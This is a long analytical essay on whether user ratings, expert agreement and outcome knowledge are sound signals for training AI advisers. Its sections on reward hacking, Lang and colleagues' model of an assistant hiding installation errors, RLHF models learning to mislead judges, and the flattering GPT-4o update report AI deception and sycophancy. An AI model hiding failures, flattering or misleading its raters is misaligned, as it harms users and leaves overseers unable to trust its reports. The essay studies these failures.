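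When there were signs that harm had already happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and then came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". They rated these conversations well below average. But users who had come to believe something false and showed signs of acting on it still gave above-average ratings. Someone who sends a bad message may hear back within minutes, but someone who has adopted a conspiracy theory may never find out that it is false, so time alone won't correct her rating.

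These comparisons are limited because a thumbs up may apply to a whole conversation, only a fraction of which was worrying, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The low ratings after a regretted message are partly a result of how the cases were found, since the classifier often identified them by the user's regret. Still, conversations that risked weakening users' judgement scored above average, which we wouldn't expect if users had noticed and disliked the effect.

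### What training does when the rater sees only part of the picture

Before training, then, approval contains some information about quality, and more of it when people are already sure of the right answer or quickly learn the result. Training can remove that information. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores better on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives an example that matters for advice. To tell whether an answer is sourced or only looks sourced, someone has to look up the sources, an expensive step that companies leave out when they collect preferences. If the office worker trusts an answer more because it cites a regulator's guidance, she will trust it just as much if the guidance does not exist.

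Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically when this should happen. In their simplest example, an AI assistant tries to install software on someone's computer. The person sees only a log, and the assistant can keep error messages out of it. An empty log could therefore mean either that the assistant never tried the installation or that it tried, failed and hid the error.

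Call the true value of everything that happened G. The rater doesn't know what happened, so she judges by what she saw, o, and by her beliefs, B, about what could have led to it:

$$G_{\text{obs}} = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s} \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec{o})}\big[G(\vec{s})\big]$$

Here s is a possible course of events. The formula averages the value of every such course, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. With enough ratings, a reward model learns G<sub>obs</sub>, the apparent value, instead of G.

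In an example with invented numbers, a successful installation earns 4 points, a failed one loses 6 because it leaves the computer in a mess, and leaving the computer alone scores 0. An attempt succeeds half the time. When the rater sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 10% chance that an installation failed and the log doesn't show it, so she values the result at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

| What the assistant does | True value on average | Apparent value on average |
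|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −0.6 |
| Tries, and shows any error | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1 | −1 |
| Tries, and hides any error | −1 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 1.7 |

The best course is to leave the computer alone, but training on this person's ratings favours trying anyway and hiding the errors. She is careful, and she is correct about everything she can see.

More suspicion would not solve the problem. If she treated every empty log as a concealed failure, the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors. But an assistant that sensibly left the computer alone would then score −6, as if it had failed, and training would favour an attempt, which scores −1. To judge an empty log correctly, she would have to know how this particular assistant behaves, and training keeps changing its behaviour.

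Lang and colleagues prove that when ratings like these lead training away from the best behaviour, the model does at least one of two things. It makes its results look better than they are (deceptive inflation), or it gives up some real value to make a better impression (overjustification). Their example of overjustification is an assistant that fills the log with unnecessary detail. A medical chatbot might do the same by recommending a test the patient does not need, because it makes the advice look thorough.

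A missing warning in pension advice is as ambiguous as an empty log. If the chatbot does not mention charges, the worker cannot tell whether they are too small to matter or the chatbot has left out high ones. If she assumes they are small, she will rate an answer that omits high charges above one that discloses them. Lang and colleagues also mention a more troubling case that their proofs do not cover. In it, an AI system manages someone's money and falsely tells her that the money is growing, so she rates the system on evidence that the system itself supplies.

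A company could try to correct for what its raters cannot see. If it knew exactly what they saw and believed, it could in some cases infer the true values from their choices. In other cases, different sets of true values would produce the same choices, and the company could not tell them apart however many ratings it collected. The theory also assumes unlimited data and raters whose only failing is an incomplete view. It shows that the problem can arise, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

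### An early experiment and a failed replication

In the best-known experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks with known answers, then asked people to judge work the models had produced before and after training. On the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The judges had three minutes and could consult the text. On the programming task, a model wrote a short program. The judges were students who knew the programming language, and they had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

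For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' votes on a public website that compares chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
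|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, users' votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. In the first row, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% before training to 58.5% after it, which is worse than random guessing.

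The judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become lazier. The models' mistakes had become harder to find. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and used selected or invented quotations and statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the judges relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When the researchers trained a model on true correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

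In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this work, which they had set out to build on. They found that the reward models in the reading task received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the text, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained received a shortened text, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. It could therefore learn to be persuasive but could hardly learn to be right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

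They then repeated the reading experiment that used votes from the website, but gave both models the whole text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before it answered. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

Their criticism weakens the original result considerably. It does not replace the human part of the study, because they did not ask people to judge the new model's answers, and they did not repeat the other two experiments. They accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong this incentive is in ordinary training, where a company would try to avoid such gaps.

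A company training an AI adviser often cannot avoid using judges who are unable to check the answers. An annotator who compares two pension answers without the scheme's accounts or the doctor's letter lacks the evidence to check them, much like a reward model that scores arguments about a text it has never seen. The developer can fix this in a reading test by supplying the text, but no document contains the pension's future value. The two studies suggest that training on approval improves the answers if the judge has what she needs to recognise a correct one, and may mainly make them more convincing if she does not.

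In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings were almost perfectly satisfied, yet would have been better off buying nothing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language before and after training on feedback: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top mark for satisfaction, an increase of 48%, but all four kinds also became more common in a marketplace scenario.

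### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one public case of this kind, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained on 2 May that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed that user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because it can favour agreeable answers.

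Before the release, OpenAI tried the new version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, and it decided to release the model based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The company made several changes at once and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs ratings, so its explanation remains a judgement. Other findings make it plausible. Jones and colleagues found that, of the chatbot's tactics, flattery was the most closely associated with changing people's minds. In the British trial, people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that had flattered them. Neither study varied the flattery at random, so neither proves that it was the cause. But if flattery does make people more willing to accept an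 answer, their acceptance is a poor test of whether the answer is good.

### What the defenders can still claim

Defenders of immediate ratings can reply that OpenAI's failure came from how it used the signal. OpenAI rewarded the chatbot directly for pleasing users, whereas Meta, after finding similar faults in its users' reactions, used those reactions only to help choose among candidate replies. A thumbs up does less to favour a flattering answer if the answer must first pass a signal that penalises flattery.

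Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into weakening the user's judgement, collected 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so its choices did not depend only on what users liked. Selecting answers this way made harmful ones neither much more nor much less common. That is a better result than users' ratings alone would suggest, since users seemed to like harmful conversations, but it means the preference model offered little protection against harmful answers.

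Chandna and colleagues also distinguish users from paid annotators, and point out that the known failures in real products came from training on users' feedback. An annotator is harder to flatter because the plan being praised is not her own. But she is no better than a user at valuing a pension, and she knows less about the person asking.

The reply works best for advice that the user can check, either because she knows the subject or because she will soon see the result. If the office worker asks for a letter requesting a valuation from her old pension scheme, she can tell whether it says what she wants. If she asks how to download a statement and the instructions are wrong, she will find out within minutes, and a rating given after she has tried them will reflect that. The results of Jones and colleagues are encouraging for requests like these, because people who learned the right answers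 became more cautious about an unreliable chatbot.

Some raters cannot check advice only because they lack a document that the company could give them. A rater who can read the user's tenancy agreement, for example, can check whether the chatbot described the notice period correctly. When Chandna and colleagues gave the reward model the missing text and made other changes, training on preferences made the answers more accurate.

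Approval at the time does not show that advice is good when people are deciding whether to move a pension, stop taking a medicine that prevents strokes, or accept a settlement that rules out any later claim. People ask about these decisions because they are unsure, and it may take years for anything to show that the advice was wrong. Under these conditions, participants trusted a chatbot that was always wrong as much as one that was always right.

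Personal advice falls somewhere in between. A woman who asks for help with a message to her partner knows the relationship far better than any annotator or professional could, but she is judging how the message reads, and its value depends on how her partner will take it. Some users who sent such messages regretted them immediately, and a thumbs up they gave before sending would have counted as a success in the training data.

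## Does agreement among experts show that advice is right?

Users' approval is a poor guide to pension advice, so a company might instead ask three pension specialists to compare the two answers. If all three preferred the advice to stay, most people would conclude that it was right. Professional review and second opinions both rely on this inference from agreement to correctness. Its strength depends on how often specialists agree and why.

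### How much doctors agree

Medicine has the most data. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012), 30 American and Canadian physicians read the same 319 reports about patients whose health had got worse after they left hospital. Each physician rated on a six-point scale whether medical care had caused the problem, and the researchers counted a score of 4 or more as an adverse event.

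The physicians were unanimous on only seven cases, and in all seven they found no adverse event. The closest they came to unanimously finding one was a case with 28 votes out of 30. One physician found adverse events in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. Neither experience nor attitudes to patient safety explained the differences. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.26 for a typical pair of physicians.

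Kappa can be low even when two people give the same answer most of the time. It compares their actual agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement they would reach by chance, p<sub>e</sub>:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two specialists each approve 90% of a chatbot's answers. If they assigned their approvals at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. If they actually agree on 87%, kappa is 0.05/0.18 = 0.28, about the same as for Forster's physicians.

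Other studies found much the same. Strahl and colleagues cite one review of earlier research in which the average kappa was 0.31, and another in which it ranged from 0.32 to 0.70. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) covers 7,533 pairs of independent reviews of hospital records in New York State. Both physicians found an adverse event in 10% of the pairs, and they disagreed sharply in 12.9%.

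*Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) reports more encouraging results. In the study, 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 mishaps, and their agreement was statistically significant on whether the care was appropriate, whether someone had made an error, and whether better monitoring would have helped. The researchers concluded that the field was ready for common standards. But a p-value below 0.0001 shows only that the reviewers agreed more than chance would predict, and with that many reviewers, even modest agreement would be significant.

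### How several verdicts add up

A weak reviewer can still be useful in a group. Forster and colleagues estimated that an average physician recognised 64% of true adverse events (the sensitivity) and correctly ruled out 83% of other cases (the specificity). They estimated that 46.4% of cases were adverse events.

Before anyone reviews a case, the odds that it is an adverse event are therefore 0.464/0.536 = 0.87. A physician says yes to 64% of adverse events and 17% of other cases, so each yes multiplies the odds by 0.64/0.17 = 3.76:

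| Reviews, all positive | Odds | Probability of an adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 2 | 12.3 | 92% |
| 3 | 46 | 98% |

Each no multiplies the odds by 0.36/0.83 = 0.43, so two positive reviews and one negative give 84%. Forster and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants 95% certainty needs at least three reviewers, all of whom say yes. (They also write that two reviewers can give at most 75% certainty, but their own figures give 92%.)

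By this arithmetic, agreement among three mediocre pension specialists would be nearly as good as an answer key. The weak point is the source of the 64% and 83% figures.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Nobody knew which cases were truly adverse events, so the researchers had to estimate the reviewers' accuracy from the votes alone. They used latent class analysis, which assumes that each case has a hidden true answer, yes or no. A computer starts with a guess about how common adverse events are and how accurate the reviewers are. It uses that guess and the votes to calculate how likely each case is to be an adverse event, re-estimates the reviewers' accuracy from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. These steps are meant to find the figures that make the actual pattern of votes most probable.

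The method assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so that when one physician misses a true adverse event, another is no more or less likely to miss it. Under that assumption, reviewers can agree more than chance would predict only because they are responding to the truth. The method therefore gives higher accuracy estimates to reviewers who usually vote with the others than to those who usually vote alone. It estimated a sensitivity of 6% for the physician who found adverse events in only 7% of cases. The votes and the estimates would have been the same if that physician had been right and the other 29 had shared a mistaken idea of what harm looks like.

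Some of the results also look too certain. A case with 11 yes votes out of 30 had a 16% chance of being an adverse event. With 13 yes votes the chance was 93%, and with 14 it was over 99%, although most of the physicians had voted no. Forster and colleagues question whether every case has a yes-or-no answer, because medical care can be partly to blame for a bad outcome.

### What shared errors do to the arithmetic

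Statisticians have a simple way to discount opinions that go wrong together. If n reviewers' errors have an average correlation of r, then the group is worth about this many independent reviewers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n, but correlated errors cancel less, so the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The group therefore counts as n independent people when r is 0 and as one person when r is 1.

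| Correlation between errors | 3 reviewers count as | 9 count as | 30 count as | Most that any number can count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | no limit |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

As a crude model of how this could affect the 98%, suppose that on 44% of cases all the reviewers follow the same professional habit, so they give the same verdict and are right only as often as one reviewer would be. They judge the remaining cases independently.

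| Reviews, all positive | Errors independent | Same habit on 44% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 77% |

In the last column, a unanimous verdict from thirty reviewers is no more reliable than the verdict of one. Thirty independent reviewers who each miss a third of adverse events would almost never all recognise the same one, so if all thirty blame medical care, they are almost certainly following the shared habit. Forster's physicians never unanimously blamed medical care, so they did not share a habit this strong. A weaker one would be harder to detect from the votes.

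### Nine AI judges with about two votes

A company that cannot afford three specialists for every answer might use a panel of language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges would. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report this result in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic grading.

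In the main test, nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 judges with independent errors. Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of questions. One of them, RewardBench, asks which of two chatbot answers is better and has fixed correct answers. The correlation on RewardBench was 0.44, which makes the nine models equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

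| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine correct | Best single judge correct | Majority, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same, with other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations fits better? | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better? | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

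The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, though a company without an answer key would not know which judge that was. On the main task, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Using judges from different companies barely helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the most similar pair was one model from Anthropic and one from Google. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Kohli also tried a method closely related to latent class analysis, but on the main task it did slightly worse than a simple majority vote (70.7%). The method has no way to recognise mistakes that the judges share, so it cannot discount them.

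People's errors overlapped less than the models' did. Panels of ten human annotators were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable and compares their answers with the majority answer of similar people. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ.

### Where physicians disagreed about AI answers

Physicians who judge chatbots' answers disagree about as much as those who judge other doctors. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of the judgements that OpenAI had collected to check its automatic grader. Usually two physicians decided whether a reply met one written criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians said yes 77% of the time, and two people who said yes at random that often would disagree on only 35% of cases.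 The implied kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is about 0.36.

The researchers attributed 2.4% of the variation in these yes-or-no verdicts to differences between strict and lenient physicians and 15.8% to differences between criteria. The other 81.8% was specific to the case. This remainder includes both noise and real differences in quality, as when both physicians pass a good reply and fail a bad one, though Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as noise. Judging by the kappa of 0.36, differences in quality account for about a quarter of the remainder.

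The rest is noise. Two physicians may read the same case differently, or one physician may judge it differently on another day. The data cannot separate these two sources because no physician judged the same case twice. But in a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw a borderline sample again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

The 2.4% contrasts sharply with Forster and colleagues' finding that one physician was almost ten times as likely as another to see an adverse event. HealthBench's physicians had specific written criteria, which may have made them similarly strict while still leaving room to disagree about how the criteria applied to a particular reply. A company would therefore gain little by excluding unusual raters. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points.

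Missing information made more difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more often when medicine had no settled answer than when there was no uncertainty. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that they disagreed.

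This finding could have more practical value than Borgohain and Mariathas suggest. They play it down because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. But if supplying the missing context brought the third group down to the level of the first, disputes across all three groups would fall by about 30%, from 19% of cases to 13%. The real gain could be smaller, because the conversations may differ in other ways.

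### Writing a better rating task

For the pension question, the company can give every specialist the scheme's accounts and the doctor's letter. If the worker never supplied them, the task can tell specialists to assume that the scheme has enough money and that the worker is in good health. Otherwise one specialist may picture a healthy client and another a sick one, and both may give the right advice for the client they have in mind.

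The company could instead ask whether the chatbot tried to find out. But HealthBench's criteria about seeking context had the most disputes of any group (30.0%), perhaps because physicians had to decide for themselves which questions a reply should have asked. A criterion such as "asks about her health and the state of the scheme" would leave raters less to decide than "asks for relevant information".

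Questions without a settled answer can still be included. The results suggest that specialists who don't know how markets will perform can still agree on whether an answer expresses that uncertainty. HealthBench's criteria about expressing uncertainty had the lowest rate of disputes, at 19.2%.

A company should also give some specialists the same case twice, a few weeks apart. If they often contradict themselves, it needs more ratings per case. If each specialist is consistent but they contradict each other, it needs to find out what they disagree about, and averaging their ratings would hide that.

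Giving raters facts is a safer way to raise their agreement than having them confer. Two specialists who discuss a case will often end up agreeing, but another pair who discuss it separately may settle on a different answer.

### Do experts' verdicts match their own predictions?

A doctor who calls an operation appropriate presumably expects the patient to do better with it. McClellan and Brook (1992), in *Appropriateness of Care*, tested this for carotid endarterectomy, in which surgeons clear a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent a stroke. In an earlier study by the research organisation RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a panel of experts had rated how appropriate the operation was for many kinds of patient. For 45 of these kinds, McClellan and Brook asked the same experts to estimate the chance of outcomes such as a stroke within a year, with and without the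 operation. They then used each expert's estimates to calculate how appropriate the operation was.

The verdicts and the calculations had a significant positive correlation for only two of the eight physicians. The correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.45, so at least one physician tended to favour the operation for patients who had less to gain from it by that physician's own figures. One reason was that the physicians expected seriously ill patients to do badly with or without surgery. The other was that a patient's symptoms and history affected the physicians' verdicts far more consistently than their predictions.

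Experts can agree on a recommendation that their own forecasts don't support. Three pension specialists might all advise a worker to stay in a pension scheme because that is what cautious advisers say, even though their projections of the worker's income favour moving. A company that collects only recommendations would miss this conflict. It could also ask each specialist what income the worker would have at 75 under each choice. If a specialist's forecast conflicts with her recommendation, she can explain why. She may value security, which projected income leaves out, or she may be repeating a rule she has never checked.

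McClellan and Brook's result does not show that the verdicts were wrong. The calculation needed numerical probabilities, which doctors seldom have to state, so those numbers could have been wrong instead. However, the panel's predictions for common kinds of patient closely matched the pattern of actual stroke rates, which is some evidence that the numbers were right.

### Expert consensus against later results

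Shekelle, Chassin and Park (1998), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria*, compared an expert panel's ratings with the results of later randomised trials of the same operation. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 kinds of patient and refuted none.

This is the best evidence that expert consensus can be right before the results are known. It is compatible with the 1992 study, because the trials tested the panel's combined rating, in which individual experts' errors may have cancelled out. But those 44 kinds of patient accounted for only about 30% of the operations that surgeons performed in 1981. Trials had not settled who was right about the rest, where experts may have had less evidence to rely on.

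Studies of heart patients also favour the panels, though their methods are weaker. *Validity of Criteria Used for Detecting Underuse of Coronary Revascularization* (1995) followed 671 patients who, by a panel's criteria, needed surgery or another procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Among those who had such a procedure within a year, 9% died, compared with 16% of those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for patients' backgrounds and medical risks, but the study was not randomised, so doctors may have passed over the frailest patients.

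Kuntz, Tsevat and colleagues, in *Expert panel vs decision-analysis recommendations for postdischarge coronary angiography after myocardial infarction*, compared an expert panel's recommendations with those of a computer model. Both covered which patients should have an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries in the weeks after leaving hospital following a heart attack. Across 36 scenarios, the panel's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the model's predicted gain in healthy life. The typical predicted gain was 0.59 years where the panel thought the examination appropriate. Where the panel thought it inappropriate, the model still predicted a gain of 0.24 years, or about three months, often at a cost per year gained similar to that of common treatments.

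So the panel ranked the patients fairly well but set a cutoff that excluded some who would have benefited. Agreement about ranking is useful for training, since a reward model learns from comparisons, but an adviser also has to set a cutoff. Specialists may agree that moving a pension makes more sense for sick clients than for healthy ones and still be wrong about how sick a client has to be before moving it makes sense.

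### When agreement is evidence and when it is habit

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence that advice is right when they can judge it against something other than their profession's customs, such as research. Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004), in *Profiling Quality of Care*, had 12 reviewers judge a year of care for 70 patients. The reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences in care, was 0.46 for diabetes and high blood pressure, where research had established what good care looks like. It was between 0.16 and 0.26 for chronic lung disease and a group of short illnesses, where there was less evidence. Reliability was higher for diabetes and high blood pressure because reviewers could recognise more differences between good and poor care, not because they were less biased or erratic.

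The New York reviews fit this pattern. Physicians agreed most about wound infections, which are visible in the record, and least about failures to diagnose or treat, where they have to imagine what a better doctor would have done. Pension advice raises both kinds of question. When specialists agree that an answer left out yearly charges, anyone can check the claim. But their agreement that a cautious woman of 52 should not move her money may be based on sound evidence about risk or on what advisers usually say.

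Experts can also agree because they work in the same region or for the same kind of employer. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) found that practising physicians agreed with an expert panel about most uses of the same heart examination. But physicians in New York, and those who worked for health maintenance organisations, which both insure patients and provide their care, thought it appropriate less often than others did. A panel drawn entirely from one of those groups might agree more closely without being more accurate.

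For the pension question, a company could choose specialists who are likely to make different mistakes: an adviser who earns a percentage of the money she manages, an actuary who charges a flat fee and a counsellor from a consumer charity. If they separately reach the same verdict from the same documents, they can't be agreeing because of a shared commission. These three would probably give the company more information than ten advisers from one firm.

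Errors that experts share are more dangerous in training than in a single consultation. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors in an automatic grader mostly slow a model's learning, whereas a model can learn to trigger some systematic errors. A habit shared by a whole panel is systematic, so if the specialists always approve answers that recommend "seeking independent advice", the chatbot will learn to add the phrase whether or not it helps.

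Planted cases can show how much the specialists' errors overlap. Suppose two of them each get 20 out of 100 cases wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about four. If they are both wrong on 12, the correlation is

(0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5

and together they count as 2/1.5, or about 1.3 specialists. The answer key must come from outside the profession's usual practice, for example from arithmetic or from a trial. If a third specialist with the same habit writes it, the panel's shared mistakes will count as correct answers, and its errors will look more independent than they are.

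## Does knowing the outcome improve judgement or distort it?

Advice can be checked against what later happened to the people who took it, a standard that does not depend on a profession's habits. Findings conflict on whether raters should see these outcomes. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, people rated the chatbots much more accurately once they learned whether the product had the feature they needed. But in studies of professional review, doctors who knew how a case ended judged the same care differently from doctors who did not.

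### The same care with a different ending

In the best-known of these studies, *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and the patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the care had been appropriate.

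Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

People sometimes quote this result in a weaker form. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011), a summary on a US government patient safety website, describes reviewers as "approximately 30% more likely" to call the care substandard when the injury was severe. The original figures are in percentage points, which can make a large difference. If 30% of reviewers had criticised the care after a temporary injury, a 30% relative increase would bring that to 39%, while a 31-point increase would bring it to 61%. The original figures also measure the fall in "appropriate" ratings. Since the anaesthetists could answer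 "impossible to judge", outright criticism may have risen by less.

Lay people do the same. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision to operate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), once in a version where he survived and once where he died. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version.

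| Who decided to operate | Study | Rating if he survived | Rating if he died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient | 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Doctor | 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The larger effect in 2023 may be due to the change in design, because some of the students had remembered their first rating and repeated it.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but outcomes had influenced their ratings anyway. In the replication, only 44 people thought outcomes should not count, and they too gave higher ratings when the man survived (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought outcomes should count. So a company that told its raters to ignore outcomes would be asking many of them to do something they disagree with.

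Clients also judge the people who manage their money by results. *Good decision vs. good results* reports three experiments in which one participant made a risky investment for another. The second participant knew exactly what the strategy was but still rated and paid the first according to the random result.

### Bad luck and good luck

Most of these studies compare a good ending with a bad one, so they cannot show which ending distorts judgement. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added a group who learned no outcome. They gave 191 Dutch doctors four cases that earlier researchers had written to depict care ranging from excellent to poor. The table shows the share of doctors who called the care adequate in three of the cases.

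| Case | Told it ended well | Told nothing | Told it ended badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Injury (below-average care) | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome did not affect doctors' judgements. In the others, doctors judged good care more harshly when it ended badly and poor care more leniently when it ended well. Among doctors who did not know the outcome, approval was 76 points higher for the good care than for the poor care. That gap would shrink to 20 points if doctors knew that the good care had ended badly and the poor care had ended well.

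The doctors also showed hindsight bias, which means overestimating how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Doctors who weren't told how the abdominal case ended put the chance of a bad outcome at 15% on average, while those told that it had ended badly put it at 32%. Hindsight bias contributes to outcome bias, since ignoring a 32% risk is worse than ignoring a 15% one, but Baron and Hershey found outcome bias even when they stated the exact risk.

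Raters' comments can suggest that they judged only the reasoning, even when knowing the outcome changed their marks. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, asked 62 supervisors to mark trainee doctors out of 10, where 6 is a pass. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. Trainees in cases like this scored 6.26 on average if the patient recovered, but 5.25, a fail, if the diagnosis was wrong and the patient got worse. Yet 97% of the supervisors' written comments were about how the trainee had reasoned, and writing them did not lead supervisors to change their marks.

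The lower mark may have been fairer. In both versions, the trainee failed to consider a second plausible diagnosis, and supervisors who knew about the harm listed more faults. An experiment like this shows that at least one of two marks for the same work is wrong, but not which one.

### A survey in which the outcome hardly mattered

*Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* (2002) reports that University of Iowa researchers found much less outcome bias when they tested a new way of gathering evidence for malpractice trials. They sent case summaries to randomly chosen doctors and asked whether they would have referred the patient to a specialist. Those who replied included 219 family doctors. The researchers also wrote three altered versions of two of the cases. Changing the patient's symptoms affected the doctors' answers a lot, but changing how the case ended had little effect.

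Three altered versions are weak evidence against 21 pairs. The summaries also quoted expert witnesses for both sides, so doctors probably realised that something had gone wrong in every version. But the wording of the question may explain part of the difference. A doctor asked whether she would have referred the patient has to go back to the symptoms, while one asked whether another doctor's care was appropriate can reason backwards from the outcome. Nobody seems to have tested the two questions side by side. A company could easily ask a pension specialist for her own recommendation before showing her the chatbot's answer.

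### When an outcome is evidence about the advice

Learning the outcome helped the shoppers because it revealed a fact that was already on the chatbot's product list. Whether a television had 8K resolution, for example, did not depend on luck.

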